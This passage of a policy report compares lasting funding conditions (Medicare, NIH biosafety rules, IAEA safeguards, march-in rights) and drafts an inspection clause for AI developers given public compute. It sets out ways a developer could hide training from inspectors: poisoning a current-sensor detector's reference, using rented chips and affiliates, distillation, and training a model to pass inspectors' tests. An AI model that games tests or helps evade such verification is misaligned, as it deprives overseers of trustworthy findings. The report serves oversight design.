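Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans, accounts for about a quarter of national spending on hospital care. To be paid by Medicare, a hospital must sign an agreement and meet the conditions of participation, which are federal standards on matters such as nursing, infection control and patients' rights. The standards cover the hospital's care of all its patients, including those with private insurance, so the arrangement is a working example of firm-wide access.

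State officials or an approved private accreditor, such as the Joint Commission, check compliance. Inspectors arrive unannounced, usually at least once every three years, and officials can also come after a complaint. They read patients' records, watch staff at work and interview them. Under federal law, refusing to give inspectors immediate access is itself a ground for excluding a hospital from the programme, so officials do not have to prove that the hospital was hiding poor care.

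If inspectors find a serious failure, the hospital normally submits a plan to correct it, and the inspectors return to check whether it has. Medicare can end the agreement in as little as 23 days if patients are in immediate danger, and otherwise usually allows about 90 days. In 2018 it threatened to stop paying Vanderbilt University's hospital in Tennessee after a patient died from being given the wrong drug, and withdrew the threat when the hospital submitted an acceptable plan.

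Medicare very rarely carries out its threat to cut off funding to a general hospital. The best-known exception is Martin Luther King Jr.-Harbor Hospital in Los Angeles, which failed a final inspection in August 2007. It lost about $200 million a year in federal money and closed its emergency room and wards almost at once. That outcome shows why hospitals obey, but also why officials hesitate to impose a penalty that harms the patients who depend on the hospital. Demanding a correction plan is easier for an inspector than cutting off funding.

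Hospitals have been free to leave Medicare since it began paying them in 1966, but hardly any general hospitals do, even though the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments has found for years that they fall short of the average hospital's costs. Hospitals stay because they have to pay for their buildings and most of their staff whether or not Medicare patients come, and few could replace a quarter of their business. In the terms of the compliance model, future support is always large, and the government never has to recover a past payment to enforce the duty.

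Hospitals' dependence on the money also let officials add duties later. In 2021 the government required staff at hospitals and other facilities in the programme to be vaccinated against Covid-19, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the rule take effect. A developer considering a similar continuing arrangement would reasonably want to know which duties the government could add once the developer depended on the money.

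### Biology rules that cover a whole institution

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued its first guidelines on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. The guidelines do not have the general force of law, but institutions must follow them as a condition of receiving NIH money for this kind of research.

The condition applies to more than the project that NIH funds. Under the April 2024 edition of the guidelines, an institution that receives any NIH support for such research must make sure that all such research it conducts or sponsors complies, "irrespective of the source of funding". If a university has one NIH grant for work on modified viruses and nine similar projects paid for by companies and charities, all ten must follow the guidelines. If it had no NIH support for such research, none would have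 to, unless another funder or a local law required it.

The institution does most of the checking itself. It must set up a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom have no other connection with it. The committee reviews experiments, and the institution must report significant problems, violations and accidents to NIH, generally within 30 days. NIH visits committees but has no resident inspectors. This arrangement is much weaker than verification access because a government that relied on it would mostly see what the institution's own committee had noticed and reported.

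If a privately funded project commits a violation, NIH can suspend or end its funding for recombinant DNA research across the institution, or require the institution to get approval in advance for each new project. It has usually chosen milder penalties. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave two patients abroad an experimental gene therapy without the required approvals. He lost some of his NIH funding and had to accept closer supervision, but the university as a whole kept its NIH support.

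Universities have stayed under these guidelines for about 50 years because they keep applying for grants. NIH provided about $44 billion for research in fiscal year 2023, or 43% of all federal research funding, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Intellectual Property* (2026). A large medical school would have to give up NIH support for the whole field to exempt its privately funded projects from the guidelines.

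Companies without such support can comply voluntarily, and many do. NIH encourages them to register a committee and offers some protection for their trade secrets, but it can't punish them if they stop complying. Some come under the guidelines indirectly, such as those that test a gene therapy at a university hospital that receives NIH money. Others must comply because of local rules. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone doing recombinant DNA work there, including companies, and biotechnology firms still settled in the city.

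Conditions on grants, like conditions on public compute, do not cover rich private laboratories that have never applied for a grant. Cambridge closed this gap by passing a law, which shows that the requirements in a funding condition can later become a general rule once people are used to them.

### Nuclear duties that follow the equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Most states have accepted inspection of all their nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel have not joined the treaty. The IAEA applies safeguards there under item-specific agreements, which cover particular reactors, fuel, equipment or other supplies. The supplying country typically makes these safeguards a condition of the sale.

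The agreements cover the supplied item and what it produces. If a country imports a reactor and fuels it with its own uranium, the plutonium that forms in the fuel comes under safeguards too. The duty ends only when the item leaves the country under agreed terms, or when the agency determines that it has been used up or is no longer usable for nuclear purposes. In 1973 the agency's board decided that new agreements should tie their duration to the use of the supplied items. After that, a contract could no longer be relied on to end inspections after, say, 20 years while the reactor still ran.

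Canada supplied and helped to finance the Karachi nuclear plant, which began commercial operation in 1972 under safeguards that Canada, Pakistan and the International Atomic Energy Agency had agreed on in 1969. At the end of 1976, Canada stopped supplying fuel, parts and technical help because Pakistan would not accept stricter controls. Pakistan learned to make its own fuel and was using it by 1980. Although Pakistan no longer depended on Canada, the reactor stayed under safeguards until it shut down in 2021.

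Inspectors kept their right to inspect Pakistan's reactor, but their inspections became less reliable. While Canada supplied the fuel, they could compare what arrived with what the reactor used. They lost that independent record when Pakistan started making its own fuel, and in 1981 the agency reported that it could no longer be sure of detecting a diversion. Pakistan accepted additional surveillance over the following two years. A developer that moved from government chips to its own could cause the same problem, because inspectors could no longer check its declarations against the government's logs.

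Item-specific safeguards also left a country's other facilities uninspected. While inspectors were visiting the Karachi reactor, Pakistan built an enrichment plant at Kahuta and later a plutonium reactor at Khushab, neither of them under safeguards, and made nuclear weapons from their output. Project-bound access to an AI developer would likewise miss the developer's other projects, and the Pakistani case shows that a determined party can exploit this gap for decades without formally breaking its agreement.

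India's use of a Canadian reactor shows the risk of supplying technology without lasting inspection requirements. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, in return for a promise to use it only for peaceful purposes. There were no international inspections. India used plutonium from the reactor in a 1974 nuclear test, which it described as a peaceful explosion. Canada could end its cooperation but could not take back the reactor.

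The United States supplied reactors and fuel to India's Tarapur power station under a 30-year agreement signed in 1963. It stopped sending fuel in the early 1980s, and France took over the supply. When the agreement expired in 1993, India disputed whether it still had any obligations, but it signed a new safeguards agreement with the IAEA the next year. India still wanted foreign fuel and suppliers wanted safeguards, so India accepted safeguards that a clearer clause would have required. It might not have accepted them if it had found enough fuel at home.

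### A power over inventions that agencies have never used

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies keep the patents on inventions they make with federal research money. In exchange, the funding agency keeps march-in rights, which allow it to require the patent owner to license the invention to someone else, or to grant the licence itself if the owner refuses.

An agency can use the power in four situations: the owner isn't taking effective steps to bring the invention into use, there is an unmet health or safety need, the owner isn't meeting federal requirements for public use, or someone has broken the rules on manufacturing in the United States. Like nuclear safeguards, the duty applies to what public support produced. It binds later owners and exclusive licensees, and it lasts until the patent expires, which may be many years after the grant ends.

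Agencies had never exercised this condition as of February 2026, according to GAO, although on paper it is one of the most durable funding conditions in American law. They had received about a dozen petitions to exercise it, mostly about drug prices, and had declined them all.

The longest dispute was over Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost an uninsured patient up to $178,000 a year. The drug relied on three patents from University of California research that the health and defence departments had partly funded. Petitioners argued several times between 2016 and 2021 that, at such a high price, the invention was not available on "reasonable terms". In March 2023 the health department rejected the last petition because the drug was already widely available. It added that the procedure was lengthy and the patents had little time left. If a patent has four years left and the proceedings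 take three, a new manufacturer benefits for at most one year.

The agency also has to prove that the invention came from its money. Some patents omit federal support or report it incorrectly, so officials may have to search publications and old funding agreements to establish the link. An inspector who claimed a right over models trained on subsidised chips would need the same kind of proof, and training records are easier to lose than patents.

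Officials tried to make the power easier to use in December 2023, when they published draft guidance that would let agencies consider a product's price. The draft attracted 51,762 comments, about 91% of them in favour. Universities opposed it because they thought it would make companies less willing to license university inventions. Two years later, the agencies still hadn't agreed on a final version and had no timetable for one.

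The power came closest to use in a political dispute. IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025) reported that on 8 August 2025, while the Trump administration was withholding research money from Harvard, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the university a letter accusing it of breaking its obligations over federally funded patents and announcing a review. According to the law firm article MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, he invoked two separate powers. One was to march in, which means licensing the patents to others. The other was to take ownership of inventions that Harvard had not disclosed or claimed in time, a simpler matter of missed deadlines. AIP, which publishes science policy news, reported criticism from a patent-rights group that no administration had marched in before. GAO's finding that no agency had ever used march-in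 rights came six months after the letter.

March-in rights may have had some effect even though they have never been used. Several people GAO interviewed called them valuable leverage for getting inventions onto the market, but this is hard to test because nobody can observe which owners would otherwise have left their patents idle. After the government's 45 years of refusing to use these rights, though, a company setting a drug's price has little reason to fear them. The Harvard letter might revive that fear, but mainly among institutions that have quarrelled with the government for other reasons.

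### Which conditions lasted

| Case | Support | Condition | Main checks | How long recipients depended on it | When they could leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rescues | Capital from the Treasury | Limits on pay, among others | Weak at first, then a Special Master and audits | Under a year for the strongest; several years for many small banks | The strongest repaid and the limits ended |
| Medicare | Payment for treating patients | Federal standards for the whole hospital | Unannounced inspections | Since 1966, with no end in sight | Almost all stayed |
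| Recombinant DNA | NIH research grants | Safety rules for all such work, however funded | The institution's own committee and reports to NIH | About 50 years for research universities | Universities stayed; companies without grants comply voluntarily |
| Karachi reactor | Reactor, fuel and technical help | Safeguards on the plant and its products | IAEA inspectors | Until about 1980 | Safeguards continued until 2021 |
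| March-in rights | Federal research money | Duty to license the invention in some situations | Agency inquiry, usually after a petition | Until the research grant ended | The duty follows the patent, but no agency has enforced it |

Access lasted for two reasons. Hospitals and universities kept granting it because they wanted the next payment. Pakistan remained subject to inspection after it stopped needing the supplier, because the agreement tied inspection to a reactor it kept using. Neither reason applied to the large banks, which wanted no further support and could end their duty to give access by repaying their debt.

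A long-lasting condition was not necessarily enforced. March-in rights last as long as the patent, but nobody has the routine job of checking whether owners comply, and every use would begin with a difficult political decision. Medicare and the IAEA have permanent inspectors who visit whether or not anyone suspects a violation. Medicare also has a mild first response, the correction plan, so officials can act on a small failure without closing a hospital. Agencies have never used march-in rights, probably partly because the only remedy is so drastic.

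How long the conditions lasted was unrelated to how much of a recipient's work they covered. The biology rules and Medicare's conditions cover privately funded work, and institutions have tolerated that for decades. But both were in place before most of today's recipients had built their businesses, and both apply equally to competitors. An AI developer that had to open its private training runs to verification while its main rival did not would have a stronger reason to object.

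The five cases can't prove that any of these features caused access to last. They were chosen because they are well documented and differ from one another, and other causes are easy to find. Medicare's inspections are part of a popular programme that Congress has never tried to abolish, and Pakistan had reasons to avoid an open breach with the IAEA that had little to do with the wording of its agreement.

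None of the cases closely matches AI development. Medicare buys a service that hospitals have to provide locally, so they can't move away to avoid its inspectors. The leading AI developers have more private money available than any university, which makes them most like the large banks of 2009, which left government funding as soon as they could. Nuclear safeguards offer the most useful contrast. A reactor runs for decades in one place and its fuel can be weighed, whereas AI chips may be out of date in a few years. An inspection duty that applied only to the subsidised chips would end when the developer replaced them, but the models trained on them, or copies and descendants of those models, could remain in use.

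## Writing an inspection clause that outlasts the funding

To outlast the chips a government pays for, an inspection clause should also cover the models trained on them and run for a fixed number of years, regardless of what happens to the funding. The hypothetical developer from earlier gets 4,000 public chips free for 180 days and rents another 20,000 from a private cloud company. Its contract might include the following terms.

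### A draft clause

1. Inspectors may examine all work on the public chips and every model that the developer trains, alters or runs on them. They may also examine later models built from those models, wherever the developer keeps them.
2. Twice a year, the developer will declare all AI chips that it and its affiliates own or rent, and all training of any model that exceeds 10²⁵ operations in total. Inspectors may check these declarations against invoices, cloud providers' records and samples of training logs, and may count the chips. An affiliate is any company under common control with the developer, or any company that trains models exclusively for it.
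3. An independent inspection body will choose the inspectors, and the funder will pay them. Nobody may inspect the developer while holding its shares, or within two years of working for it or a competitor.
4. Inspectors will give ten working days' notice of a routine visit, and two of a visit about a specific discrepancy. They may visit the public computing centre without notice.
5. Inspectors will read secret material on the developer's premises and devices. They may take away their findings, but no model weights, code or training data.
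6. The developer refuses inspection if it withholds a record or a member of staff for more than three working days after a deadline, or if it alters or destroys records. It may ask an arbitrator to rule within ten working days on whether a request is too broad, and must preserve the records meanwhile.
7. After a refusal, the funder will suspend computing time at once. If the refusal lasts 30 days, the funder will publish it and reclaim a tenth of the award's value for each further month.
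8. These duties last seven years from signing, even if the developer uses up its computing time, repays the award or leaves the programme. The funder may weaken them only with the inspection body's consent, and only 60 days after publishing the change and its reasons.

### Reasons for the terms

The clause gives inspectors deep access to the subsidised work and a rough account of the developer's other work. Full access across the firm would reveal more, but the developer would want more support in return, and a US court might not uphold the requirement.

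The threshold of 10²⁵ operations comes from EU guidelines, which presume that a model trained with more than this carries systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and keep records of how it estimated the figure, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A developer that sells in Europe would therefore already have much of the information the clause requires. The clause counts all training of a model together so that the developer can't avoid declaring a large run by splitting it into small ones.

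Inspectors should not depend on the developer for their income. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence if it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. There are so few leading AI developers that one could easily provide more than that share of a specialist auditor's fees. The funder could charge large recipients a fixed fee and pay inspectors from the pooled money. Intel's 2024 contract is a partial precedent, since it required the company to reimburse the Commerce Department's reasonable costs for examining Intel's projects and negotiating the agreement.

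Ten days' notice gives the developer time to gather records. Inspectors should use that time to request chip serial numbers, a map of the server racks and the names of the staff who will accompany them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends these requests for checks on exported chips. It also describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with serial-number stickers to replace machines already smuggled to China, and one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Inspectors therefore need to check people's identities and test whether the machines work.

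The inspection body can protect secrets by dividing the work so that the person who reads the training logs doesn't also see the model's design. It can also use "clean teams", as companies do in mergers, whose members see confidential files but take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. The developer's engineers must not be able to watch the inspectors' tests, because they could then train the model to pass them.

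A precise definition of refusal stops a developer from delaying an inspection for months by asking for clarification. The arbitrator protects the developer from requests that have little to do with the clause. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors before auditors publish their conclusions.

The monthly charge is a middle option between doing nothing and reclaiming the whole award. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing time in this example is worth about $35 million, and each month of refusal after the first would cost the developer $3.5 million. A start-up would notice that, but a leading developer might not, and a clause attached to land or electricity would need a larger sum. US courts may refuse to enforce an agreed payment that punishes a breach without reasonably estimating the loss, so Congress should ideally authorise the charge by law.

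### What each depth of access can establish

Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance help a funder decide what it can claim after an inspection. The table paraphrases their examples.

| Level | A conclusion that inspectors could support | What could still escape them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three weeks of tests found no sign that this model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Secret models, and differences between written policy and practice |
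| 2 | The company followed its release procedure for this model, and its safety tests gave the same results when repeated | Problems outside the sampled records, long-running concealment and undisclosed training |
| 3 | Computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties |
| 4 | The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody designing the checks knew about |

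The draft clause would let inspectors draw second-level conclusions about the subsidised project. It also includes chip declarations, which are one element of the third level, but inspectors could not claim that level for the whole firm. The contract should therefore specify what they may certify.

Findings go out of date quickly, so each conclusion should also state what would make it lapse. Brundage and colleagues suggest yearly or half-yearly reviews of slow-changing matters such as management, extra reviews when a company starts a training run or releases a model, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily.

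### Checking declared training against chip time

Baker and colleagues give a formula for comparing what a developer says it trained with the time its chips were running:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Operations are individual calculations, and utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training.

Suppose the developer declares that it trained a model with 300 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens. Active parameters are the numerical values the model uses to process each token, or piece of text. Engineers usually estimate six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 2.16 × 10²⁵ operations. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second has a peak of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. At 40% utilisation, the declared training would take 15 million chip-hours. The public chips supplied 17.28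 million, so 2.28 million are unaccounted for.

That gap is large enough for about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations of secret training, or 15% of the declared run, but this estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation.

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 28.57 million | None, and the declared run would not have fitted on the chips |
| 35% | 17.14 million | 0.14 million |
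| 40% | 15.00 million | 2.28 million |
| 45% | 13.33 million | 3.95 million |

If inspectors assume 40% and the developer achieved 45%, they credit the declared run with 1.67 million chip-hours that it didn't use. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a high but achievable figure, so that an unusually efficient developer can't hide training. However, this makes less efficient developers look suspicious. Meta reported 38–43% for its Llama 3.1 model, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% during steady training and 18% when slow restarts are included.

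*EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a smaller language model, shows how an honest developer could fail the check. The project used about 250,000 GPU hours and 5.7 × 10²² operations, with average utilisation of about 21%. At that rate, the formula accounts for 97% of the hours. An inspector who assumed 40% utilisation would account for only about 127,000 hours and might suspect that the rest went into a hidden model.

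Developers also use chips for more than their main training runs. For a model trained on the Swiss supercomputer Alps, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 2 million GPU hours of logged training, although the project received 9 million. The logged figure leaves out work such as evaluations, experiments and later stages of training. The clause therefore covers all work on the public chips. Inspectors should compare the host's log of every job with the developer's explanation before treating a gap as a sign of cheating.

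Sensors could eventually let inspectors rely less on guesses about utilisation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes an experiment in which a probe recorded the electric current of one Nvidia chip for 23.4 hours. Software that had learned only the pattern of permitted work, such as answering queries, flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, even when the training was disguised. But the method failed if the operator secretly trained a model while the reference pattern was being recorded. Adding 18 samples of training to 340 of permitted work made the software miss one disguised run, without raising any false alarms that might have warned the inspectors. A government that owns the chips could reduce this risk by recording the reference with its own software before the developer arrives. The experiment used a very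 small model and did not test an operator who adapted to the detector.

Even perfect sensors on the public machines would not detect what the developer runs on its 20,000 rented chips. Over the same 180 days, those chips supply 86.4 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is enough for 1.24 × 10²⁶ operations, almost six times the declared run and 12 times the EU threshold. An inspector limited to the project would see only a sixth of the developer's computing.

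The twice-yearly declaration would narrow this gap. If the developer declared 5,000 rented chips and the cloud company's records showed 20,000, inspectors would know that 64.8 million chip-hours needed explaining. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much capacity cloud companies supply to each customer, which would provide the cloud company's figure. A developer that rented chips through an unknown company could still hide them, and inspectors would probably need a whistleblower or an intelligence agency to find out.

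### Ways to make access last

An inspection clause is of little use after the award unless the right to inspect is still in force and the developer has a reason to respect it. Each of the mechanisms below provides one of these.

| Device | When it stops working | Who can waive it | How a firm could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival clause | On the date in the contract | The funder, by amendment | Break the promise and pay damages |
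| Payment in stages | After the last payment | The funder, by paying early | Collect the last payment, then refuse |
| Duty that follows chips or a site | When the firm stops using them | The owner or landlord; only the legislature if a statute forbids waivers | Train elsewhere |
| Recurring benefit | When the firm no longer wants it | The funder, by renewing without the condition | Replace it with private money |
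| Information rights attached to shares | When the government sells, or earlier if the agreement says so | Officials who manage the stake | Buy back the shares, or train in another company |
| Inspection that continues after repayment | On the date in the contract | The funder, in a settlement | Refuse, and negotiate a price for release |
| Statute that takes over | On repeal or expiry | The legislature; a regulator can also fail to enforce it | Move abroad, or stay below its threshold |

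The draft clause combines a survival clause with inspection that continues after repayment, because either is easy to avoid without the other. It ends on a set calendar date, so nobody can end it early by redefining when a project is complete. But if the developer refuses inspectors in year five, a court might award the government money without making the developer open its records. Intel's 2024 contract has a section on specific performance, which means a court order to do what the contract requires. An inspection clause should provide for this too, and should explain that money cannot replace the missing information.

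Payment in stages stops working once the developer has used its last chip-hours, so the government could also ask for a deposit at the start. If the developer placed $10 million with a bank and got back $2 million after each of five annual inspections, the government wouldn't have to sue to collect if the developer refused an inspection. A developer with very valuable secrets might still give up the deposit to avoid inspection, and a small one might not be able to afford it.

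Duties that pass to each new owner of the chips are harder to create by contract, because a later buyer usually hasn't signed the contract. The government can instead lease the chips or pass a law that binds later owners. US export law already binds foreign companies that resell controlled chips, under the principle that "the law follows the goods". Avellar and Grunewald suggest choosing exported chips at random and giving their owners 24–48 hours to send them in for checking. The same spot check could show whether a recipient still has its subsidised chips, but not how it uses them.

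*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could eventually report how much computing a training run used, or stop working without a valid licence. By renewing these licences only after an inspection, a government could turn a one-off supply of chips into a recurring benefit. Physical tampering and the protection of trade secrets remain open problems, and a developer could still buy chips without the feature. An inspection duty attached to a data centre lasts longer than the chips inside it, but the developer can move its most sensitive training to another site.

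Shares are a weak basis for inspection unless the government negotiates a separate right to technical records. Investors in a private company often lose their contractual information rights when it lists on a stock exchange, and ordinary shareholder rights don't cover routine checks of training logs. As a shareholder, the government would also have a financial reason to keep quiet about a bad finding.

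A statute is the best long-term replacement because it also covers firms that never took public money. EU officials can request information, evaluate general-purpose models, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* dates these powers from 2 August 2026. A European funder could suspend any part of its clause that duplicates them. Suspension is safer than termination because the contractual duty would revive if the law expired before the seven years were over.

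### Moving work to an unfunded affiliate

If a developer accepted public chips through a small subsidiary, the subsidiary might have no money to repay after a breach. The parent company should therefore sign the contract and guarantee repayment.

Ownership thresholds alone don't solve the problem. Suppose the developer and outside investors set up a new company, 45% owned by the developer, that rents the 20,000 private chips and trains models only for the developer. That stake is well below the CHIPS Act's usual 80% threshold, but the draft clause would still cover the company because it trains exclusively for the developer. The developer might respond by letting the company accept one unimportant outside customer, so the final wording should base coverage on who gets most of the benefit from the training.

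The developer could also sell a subsidised model to another company. The contract should forbid the developer from handing over the weights until the buyer has accepted the same inspection duties. A less obvious way around the clause is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older model's answers. The clause should treat the new model as derived from the old one, although distillation will often be hard to prove. Inspectors would need the training data or evidence of a statistical resemblance between the models.

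Engineers can also leave for an unfunded company and take their knowledge with them. A clause that still applied to them after they left would restrict ordinary employment, so accepting this gap is better. Inspectors can search corporate filings for hidden affiliates, as exporters do to check whether a customer is a shell company.

### When the funder wants to release the developer

These contractual protections fail if the agency agrees to remove them, as Commerce did for Intel. The agency does need some flexibility, since an inspection may be pointless after a developer has ended a project. It could keep the power to postpone a visit by up to 30 days but have to follow a slower procedure to change the scope or length of the duty.

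Publishing waivers is the easiest safeguard. It would matter most for privately held developers, which don't issue the kind of investor notice that revealed Intel's amendment. But publication deters officials only through embarrassment, so it may not deter those who are proud of a deal. It works better if officials must publish the waiver before it takes effect and explain what the public gets in return.

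Congress can act on notice of a waiver, but it might not. During a 60-day wait, a committee could hold a hearing or threaten the agency's budget. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can't give one chamber a veto over the waiver, so blocking the waiver would require a new law. A president who supported the deal could veto that law.

Giving the inspection body its own enforceable right is the strongest of the three remedies, because the agency and developer could not remove the duty without the body's consent. The body would need secure funding and members whom the agency can't dismiss for withholding that consent. It could become too friendly with developers. It could also refuse sensible changes, so the contract should let an arbitrator overrule unreasonable refusals. An agency might need new legal authority to share its power in this way.

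Officials can also release a developer from the clause without a signed waiver if they never send inspectors, much as agencies have never used their march-in rights. The contract should therefore require at least one inspection a year and let the inspection body start one itself. A short annual report that lists inspections, refusals and waivers, but no trade secrets, would show whether the clause was being used.

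### What small recipients could be spared

The full clause would be disproportionate for most users of public compute. EngGPT2's developers estimated that all its training cost €500,000, and even a first-level audit could cost about as much. The training used less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Even the largest award in the UK's open access call, 1.4 million GPU hours, would provide about 2 × 10²⁴ operations at the speed and utilisation assumed above.

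For recipients this small, the host could automatically compare its own logs with the project description and ask questions only about large discrepancies. Each year, the funder could choose one project in 20 at random for a closer review. If each review cost $20,000, a programme with 100 recipients would spend $100,000 a year, or $1,000 per recipient. Staff interviews, deposits and visits to private sites would be unnecessary without a specific suspicion, and a simple yearly statement of other chips could replace the detailed declaration.

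Small recipients should still have to keep their training records, make buyers of a subsidised model accept the same duties, and tell the funder if they grow past an agreed size, because these terms are easy to meet. Once they pass that size, the full clause would apply for the rest of the seven years. A start-up that signs while it needs public chips may agree to this readily because inspection seems far off. It should get the full terms in writing at the start, so that it knows what it will have to accept if it grows and can show the terms to its investors.
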